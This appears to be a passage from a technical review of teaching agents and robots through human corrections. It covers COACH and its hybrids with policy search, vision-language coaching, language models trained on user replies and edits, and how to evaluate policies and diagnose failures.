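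The coach in these experiments was a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, and not a person. Training worked as follows:

1. The coach looks at the camera images before each short sequence of actions and names the next step.
2. The robot carries out that instruction with its existing policy.
3. The program keeps only the runs that complete the whole task.
4. It replaces the coach's instructions in those runs with the original task instruction.
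5. It trains the policy on the result, mixed with human demonstrations.

After training, the robot works without the coach. The method has no reward model, but its third step needs a success signal, which the simulator supplied.

In 500 stalled states, naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it, but the rate rose only from about 3% to about 13%. The content of the advice mattered, since rephrasing the original instruction made almost no difference and naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish the task.

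The gains after training were larger. The researchers tested each policy on 18 long tasks in kitchens it hadn't seen.

| Policy | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 47.4% |
| Original, with the coach giving instructions during the test | 41.9% |
| Trained on extra human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on successes with a coach that saw only images | 56.8% |
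| Trained on successes with a coach that read the simulator's state | 59.3% |

The best version improved on 14 of the 18 tasks. Success at filling a kettle rose from 18% to 70%. Live coaching reduced success because the coach sometimes redirected a robot that would have finished on its own. Those bad interventions did less damage in training, where the program discarded the failed runs.

A person could take the coach's place, and Tao and colleagues mention earlier systems in which people corrected robots verbally. But their experiments don't show how well people would do as coaches. A person might give vaguer instructions than the list allows, or speak too late. The approach also can't teach a missing skill, so a robot that has never learned to turn a knob will need a takeover or a demonstration.

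### Fitting a reward model to corrections

Corrections can also be used to recover a reward function, which ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with corrections and five other kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. It treated a correction as a preference for the improved stretch of behaviour over the original. If the reward model gives the improved stretch a total of 2 and the original a total of 1, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the improved one is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%, and training raises this probability. Rewards learned from corrections were often competitive with those learned from ordinary comparisons, although they matched the true reward less closely than those from most other feedback types. Feedback that described groups of similar situations generally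 worked best. All the feedback was simulated, and each correction contained up to 50 steps of expert behaviour, which is far more information than "more" or "less" provides. An agent can keep practising against a learned reward without the teacher, but it needs many trials and may exploit the model's errors. For a physical robot with a patient teacher, training the policy directly is probably the better choice.

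### Correcting language models

People often correct language models by editing the output or replying with a complaint. An edit is like a takeover because it supplies the right output, and a complaint is like spoken advice.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models directly on users' replies, without a reward model. Suppose that a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO, but the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The program now shows the same model the question together with this reply, and calculates how probable each *token* (a word or part of a word) of the original answer would have been. It gives each token the score

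A = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the reply and 0.05 with it, its score is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. If "YES" went from 0.7 to 0.8, its score is about 0.13. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable, so the model keeps the answer and drops the extra words.

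In COACH, the designer decides what each key means, but here the model has to interpret the correction itself, and if it misunderstands, it trains on that mistake. The method therefore depends on a model that can already use the reply to improve its answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions about the user and the model, the method implicitly maximises a reward in the user's mind without ever computing it.

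They trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and its win rate on a general test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on the quality test but lost about 1 point on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Most of the gains were modest, but the training data was far from ideal because the users had been replying to older models, not the ones being trained.

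A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" tells the agent what it should have done and implies that its action was bad. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A separate judge model turns each reply into a score of +1, 0 or −1 and, if the reply contains a useful correction, into a written hint. The score acts as a reward, so this is a hybrid method. In simulations, the agent adapted to users' preferences in about ten sessions.

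Edits give the learner a more exact target. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) sets out three uses for them: as text to copy, as evidence that the user prefers the edited version, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. Copying is the simplest, and *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a commercial tool that suggests code as programmers type. After the programmer moves on, the system collects the code left where the tool made its suggestion. Another language model cuts this down to the part the tool should have suggested, and the tool's model trains on the result.

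Over five months at Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate probably didn't come from making only safe suggestions. Users outside the company accepted more suggestions too. It is less clear how much of the gain came from corrections, because the system also learns from code that programmers wrote without using a suggestion. Some of the improvement may come simply from training on recent, relevant code. Programmers also sometimes leave a quick workaround in place, which the model then learns as the right answer.

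## Testing the policy and coping with the teacher's mistakes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward that drives learning also measures the agent's progress. A COACH agent receives no reward. To evaluate its policy, the designer can compute a separate performance measure, count how often the teacher still makes corrections, or run the agent without the teacher, but each of these methods can make a poor policy look good.

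### Judging success without a reward

An outside measure reflects what the designer wanted, which may not be what the teacher wanted. In the main cart-pole test of COACH, a run's score was the sum of |p| − 1 over all time steps, where p is the cart's distance from the centre of the track. Lower scores are better, and a perfect run of 5,000 steps scores about −5,000. A teacher who cared only about the pole might let the cart settle one unit off centre. The pole would stay up for the whole run, but the score would be about 0, the same as for an agent that dropped the pole immediately.

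Researchers can avoid this mismatch by giving the teacher a goal. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), five novices typed corrections for a robot arm until it followed a preference the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Assigning the preference makes scoring possible, but it doesn't test whether people can teach their own preferences.

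Summary figures can mislead too. *From Action Labels to Sets* defines convergence time as the first moment when a method exceeds 90% of its own final success rate. When the researchers added random noise to the teacher's actions in the task of picking up a can, HG-DAgger converged earliest of any method, but only because its final success rate was 2.8%.

Counting corrections takes no extra work or equipment, but a falling count doesn't necessarily mean the policy has improved. The correction rate is the share of actions that need correcting multiplied by the share of those that the teacher corrects. If 20% of actions are bad and the teacher corrects half of them, the rate is 10%. If the rate later drops to 2%, the policy may have improved until only 4% of actions are bad, or 20% may still be bad and the teacher may now be correcting only one in ten of them.

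Teacher fatigue is a common problem. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who train TAMER agents give a lot of feedback early on and very little later. It also describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent performed worse, so frequent feedback doesn't prove that an agent is learning well.

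Trials without the teacher test the policy more reliably, because a correction can rescue a run that would have failed, as long as the program doesn't update the policy during them. A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. For example, 10 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%.

The trials also have to include situations the teacher didn't see. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a car to drive in a racing game. Half gave demonstrations to an ordinary neural network. The other half could also give instructions such as "stay within the grey track", which a language model used to design the structure of the policy. Each person decided when to stop teaching, after at least four test drives.

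On the training track, the two groups' cars had similar average-speed scores, 49.6 without instructions and 51.5 with them. The researchers then ran every policy 518 more times, on ten new tracks, from awkward starting positions and with noise in its actions. The policies from the group with instructions led by 8 to 11 points. The participants hadn't expected this gap, since the two groups' predictions for new tracks didn't differ significantly. People who can watch a policy only where they taught it may not be able to tell whether it will work elsewhere.

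Comparing the trained policy with a trivial one is also worthwhile. Zhu and colleagues excluded as an outlier one participant whose car scored 7.3, less than the 7.7 scored by a car that only steered left.

A policy that passes these trials may still need testing again later. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* points out that a correction can fix a robot's behaviour immediately, but a later change in the robot's surroundings can expose a different mistake.

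### What a simulated teacher leaves out

With P_ref as the reference policy, the standard simulated teacher in COACH experiments gives this signal at each time step:

h = sign(P_ref(s) − P(s)) with probability ε, and 0 otherwise

The program then reverses the signal with probability η, the error rate. After every episode it multiplies ε by 0.95, so the teacher gives corrections about half as often after 14 episodes as at the start, and about 8% as often after 50.

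A simulated teacher lets researchers set the error rate exactly, whereas nobody can reliably count a real person's mistakes. It also removes differences in mood and effort. COACH's developers point out that an unmotivated teacher who never gives a correction makes no mistakes but also teaches nothing.

The simulated teacher is unrealistic because it detects a difference of 0.001 as easily as a difference of 1 and responds without delay. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019) made the teacher for their own method more realistic by having it give feedback only when the two actions differed by at least 12.5% of the action range.

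A simulated teacher's mistakes are unusually easy to recover from. If 20% of its signals are wrong at random, most of the signals in every state are still right, and with repetition they outweigh the wrong ones. A person is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who misunderstands what to do when the pole leans left may always be wrong in 20% of states and right in the rest. The overall error rate is the same, but COACH will learn the wrong action in those states, however many corrections it receives.

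Real people also have advantages over simulated teachers. They repeat a correction that had too little effect, which is probably why COACH did better with people than with a simulated teacher in the cart-pole tests of Gaussian Process Coach. They can accept any policy that works, while the simulated teacher keeps correcting the agent towards one policy.

People's knowledge changes too. A reference policy has an answer for every state from the beginning, but a person may not know the best action until they have watched several attempts. Celemin and colleagues describe a robot that must swing a heavy ball on a string into a cup. If its arm can't accelerate fast enough to toss the ball up in one swing, few people could predict how many swings it needs. The researchers assume that teachers learn this by seeing what their corrections do. A teacher's early corrections may therefore be worse than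 their later ones, which the constant η doesn't capture.

Researchers can test a simulated teacher against records of real ones. *TellOnce* (2026), which is about correcting AI agents that write code, tested a simulated user on 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The person had corrected the agent in 357 of these moments and hadn't in the other 433, which were comparable. The test measured whether the simulated user spoke up at the right moments and whether it raised the right issue. When a person had made a correction, the simulated user identified the preference behind it 67% of the time. Researchers could test COACH's simulated teachers in a similar way if they recorded the states, actions and key presses of human sessions.

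### How COACH copes with wrong advice

COACH's developers tested it on the cart-pole task with the simulated teacher, making 0%, 20% and 40% of the signals wrong. They ran each method 50 times. COACH alone improved the fastest in the first episodes, but it ended up performing worse than two versions that also used a cost function. Wrong signals also did more damage to COACH alone than to the other methods.

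The single-state formula for progress under errors predicts slower learning, but it doesn't explain the worse final result. COACH finished behind the other versions even when every signal was right, so errors can't be the whole reason. The decline in the teacher's correction rate may also contribute. If all episodes were equally long, the entire run would include only as many corrections as 20 episodes at the starting rate. Late in training, the teacher gives hardly any signals that could repair an earlier mistake or refine the policy. The versions with a cost function could continue improving without them.

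D-COACH, the neural network version, may be more fragile. Scholten and colleagues tested it on swinging up a pendulum, driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft, with ten runs of each method. It failed when more than 10% of the signals were wrong, but in its 2018 cart-pole and racing tests, the replay buffer helped it learn with 20% wrong. The tasks and the teachers' habits differed, so there is no single error rate at which D-COACH stops working. A designer should test several rates on the task at hand.

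### Letting a cost function overrule the teacher

The versions of COACH that coped better use policy search to check the teacher's work. The cost function gives each episode a score, and the program works in rounds of ten episodes:

1. Run the ten episodes with different policy weights.
2. Compute the cost R of each episode and rescale the costs so that the best is 0 and the worst is 1.
3. Give each episode a share of exp(−R/λ), divided by the sum of these values over all ten episodes.
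4. Average the ten sets of policy weights according to these shares.

A small λ gives the best episodes most of the weight in the average. For example, if λ is 0.2, three episodes with rescaled costs of 0, 0.2 and 1 get weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. If their policies pushed a cart balancing a pole with forces of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the new force would be about 0.47, compared with 0.2 for a plain average. Harmful advice that led to the third policy would have almost no effect.

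In the *sequential* version, the person teaches first, then policy search takes over, making random changes to the weights. In the cart-pole test with the simulated teacher, the switch came after 50 episodes. The *simultaneous* version uses both from the start. The teacher corrects the agent during each episode, and the next episode begins with the corrected policy. These corrections replace the random changes. If the teacher gives no corrections during an episode, policy search makes random changes again. COACH's developers avoided mixing corrections with random changes because a random change can undo what a person has just taught, which makes people think the agent is rejecting their advice.

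The simultaneous version learned more slowly than COACH at first, because averaging weakens good corrections as well as bad ones. It overtook COACH after about 30 episodes when the teacher made no errors, 40 when 20% of the corrections were wrong, and 90 when 40% were wrong. It reached the best final performance of all the methods, and with 0% or 20% of corrections wrong it outperformed the policy that the simulated teacher used as its reference. Without the cost function, the agent would have had no signal that the reference could be improved.

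The sequential version was more stable because the teacher gave no signals after the 50th episode and so could no longer harm the policy. When 40% of the signals were wrong, policy search greatly improved the policy once teaching ended. The learning curve then resembled that of policy search alone, but was about 300 episodes ahead, so even very unreliable teaching had saved a lot of practice.

Unlike COACH, both versions need a reward function, since a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. They therefore can't help with the tasks that most need corrective feedback. Where a usable cost exists, the benefits can be large. On a simulated arm with 50 joints, Celemin and colleagues found that learning was tens of times faster with corrections and policy search together than with policy search alone.

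#### Using corrections only to explore

Scholten and colleagues gave the reward even more control in Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies (PPMP), which adds corrections to DDPG. A correction immediately shifts the agent's next action by at least a quarter of the action range. A separate network learns to predict corrected actions, and DDPG's critic chooses between that prediction and the policy's own action. The reward therefore determines which of the teacher's suggestions the policy keeps.

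Wrong signals from the teacher hardly slowed PPMP's learning. It also learned to land the spacecraft from a simulated teacher that could fly but couldn't land. COACH normally can't make up for such a gap in the teacher's skill, because the teacher is its only source of information about landing.

Three people then taught each task, with four recorded runs per person for each algorithm. D-COACH received many corrections but failed because the corrections were inconsistent, while PPMP learned quickly and needed fewer. PPMP had some setbacks on the hill-climbing task. The researchers think this happened because participants saw an early success and assumed the learning was finished. If so, the falling correction rate would have been misleading even though nobody was tired.

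### Teaching tasks that people can't perform

COACH's developers also tested the hybrid versions with five human teachers, who gave corrections by keyboard. On the simulated cart-pole, every method that used human advice learned about five times faster than policy search alone, and the hybrids again ended with better policies than COACH. Performance rose more steadily than with the simulated teacher but finished lower.

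The next task used a real pendulum with a motor too weak to lift the weight directly, so the policy had to swing it back and forth to build up speed and then balance it at the top. After 20 episodes, people using COACH had reached a level that policy search alone needed seven times as many episodes to reach. Policy search eventually overtook COACH, but the hybrids did best overall.

In the last task, a robot arm with three joints had to learn which joint angles would put its hand at a requested position. The hybrids' average error was 7 mm, about 40% below that of COACH alone, which implies roughly 12 mm for COACH. In the best run the error was 3 mm. The sequential version had five episodes of teaching, the same as COACH alone, so its advantage came from policy search, not extra corrections. The researchers think human vision was a limit here, especially for judging depth. A person can see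 when the hand is far from its target but has difficulty judging the last few millimetres.

The researchers then asked people to control the systems themselves. Participants practised over several attempts, and only their best one counted. They balanced most of the systems for only a few seconds and never balanced the pendulum. The policies they had taught with COACH did far better.

This supports one of the main arguments for corrective feedback, that people can teach a task they can't perform. But these tasks were particularly favourable to teaching. Someone balancing a pendulum by remote control has to react correctly within a fraction of a second, every time. A teacher who misses the moment to correct a mistake can correct it on the next attempt, and the policy keeps what it has already learned. On a slow task such as pushing a box, people may be able to control the robot well enough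 for demonstrations to work too.

### How people give advice

The kind of advice people give affects how accurate they are. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had 20 students with no machine learning experience teach an agent to drive the hill-climbing car. Ten gave *evaluative advice*, approving or disapproving of the last action. The other ten gave *informative advice*, telling the car to accelerate left or right next. The researchers explained the best strategy beforehand, and participants had about half a second to respond at each step.

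| Measure | Informative compared with evaluative advice | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Almost twice as high | Far below 0.001 |
| Number of steps with advice | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with advice | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| Rating of how well the agent followed advice | Higher | 0.115 |

The researchers counted p-values up to 0.1146 as significant because the sample was small. That limit is exactly the unrounded p-value in the last row. By the usual limit of 0.05, only the first two differences are significant. The difference in accuracy is still convincing.

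Bignold and colleagues suspect that late advice explains the difference. The best direction for the car usually stays the same for many steps, so "left" is still good advice if it arrives a step late. But an untrained agent changes its actions almost at random, so a late "bad" may punish a different action from the one the person meant. Most mistakes in informative advice came in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes.

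COACH's signals should share some of this advantage. If the policy changes smoothly from one state to the next, an action that was too weak will probably still be too weak a moment later. But the result doesn't apply directly, because "more" is a comment on the agent's action rather than an instruction to go right. The participants also had only two directions to choose from, whereas a robot arm can move in many.

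On average, 66% of the evaluative advice was positive, which agrees with earlier findings that people prefer to praise. Everyone in the evaluative group gave more approval than disapproval, and one participant gave only approval.

Asking people for more advice doesn't always help. Bignold and colleagues cite a study in which an agent constantly asked its teachers questions, and some teachers said they began to "turn their brain off". Showing people the results of their teaching may work better. In earlier work by Li's group, trainers gave more feedback and trained better agents when they could compare their agent with other people's. The group's later study of 561 museum visitors, who trained an agent to play the video game *Infinite Mario*, also supported including competition.

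### Laypeople teaching real robots

Many robot experiments use corrections from the researchers themselves, which says little about ordinary users. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tested both. Their method changes what happens during a takeover. Instead of giving the person full control, the robot carries out

(1 − α) × the person's action + α × the policy's action

where α is between 0 and 1. It falls when the two actions point in different directions, when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation or when the person pushes hard on the controls. If the person commands 1.0, the policy suggests 0.2 and α is 0.57, the robot moves with about 0.54. The policy then trains on this blended action, and no reward is involved.

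Two of the researchers gave the expert corrections. After five rounds, the robot put a can away in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger, which uses ordinary takeovers. It scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger.

Fourteen novices then corrected the same kinds of robot policy. Blending improved the policy in all four conditions, two for each task, and beat ordinary takeovers in three of them, but the gains were smaller than with expert data. On almond scooping, training on novices' ordinary takeovers reduced full success to 0% in both conditions.

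Lack of skill may not explain the whole gap between experts and novices, because the experts used a virtual reality controller, while the novices used a 3D mouse that the researchers considered easier to learn. Smith and colleagues also found no clear difference in how people rated the two methods of correcting the robot, so a person may not notice that one produces much worse training data.

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) shows how the controls can cause a teacher's mistakes. Novices taught a robot by moving its arm by hand, using a joystick or making gestures. Joystick users had to split one movement into separate shifts and rotations and think about which button to press. Gesture control sometimes lost track of the person's hand. The errors across the study included unnecessary corrections and excessive changes to the gripper's angle. Moving the arm by hand generally worked best,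 but two participants preferred gestures. If a teacher keeps making the same mistake, changing the input device may help more than using a learning algorithm that tolerates errors.

Blending reduces the effect of clumsy actions, but it relies on a policy that is already partly right, because an untrained policy would only dilute good advice. Another approach that needs no reward is to look for signals that are probably wrong. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) does this for evaluative feedback by borrowing methods for finding mislabelled training data. These methods flag an example as possibly mislabelled when the network's error on it is unusually large. They may also flag a rare but correct signal, such as the only correction a teacher ever gave for a dangerous situation.

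### Finding the cause of a failure

Many failures look alike, so it helps to change one thing at a time. A useful first step is to replace the human with a simulated teacher that makes no errors. If the agent can't learn from the simulated teacher either, the human teacher probably isn't the problem.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections become rare, but the agent still fails alone | The teacher is tired, has given up or thinks the learning is finished | Ask a rested teacher to correct recordings from early and late in training |
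| The agent succeeds only while the teacher is watching | Corrections are rescuing individual runs | Stop all updates and run the agent without the teacher |
| The policy works where the person taught it and fails elsewhere | The corrections cover too few situations | Test new starting positions, new surroundings and noisy actions |
| Corrections stay frequent, but performance doesn't improve | Contradictory advice, misunderstood keys or unsuitable learning settings | Count reversals in similar states, then repeat with an error-free simulated teacher |
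| The agent learns from a simulated teacher but not from people | Late signals or repeated mistakes that the simulation left out | Add delays and consistent errors to the simulated teacher |
| Performance rises and then falls | Harmful late advice or stale corrections | Go back to a saved policy and retrain without the latest corrections |
| Large errors disappear, but small ones remain | The teacher can't see them, or each correction is too large | Measure the error in each dimension, then try a closer camera view or a smaller e |
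| The score improves, but the teacher is dissatisfied | The outside measure leaves out something the teacher wants | Have the teacher rank recorded runs without seeing their scores |
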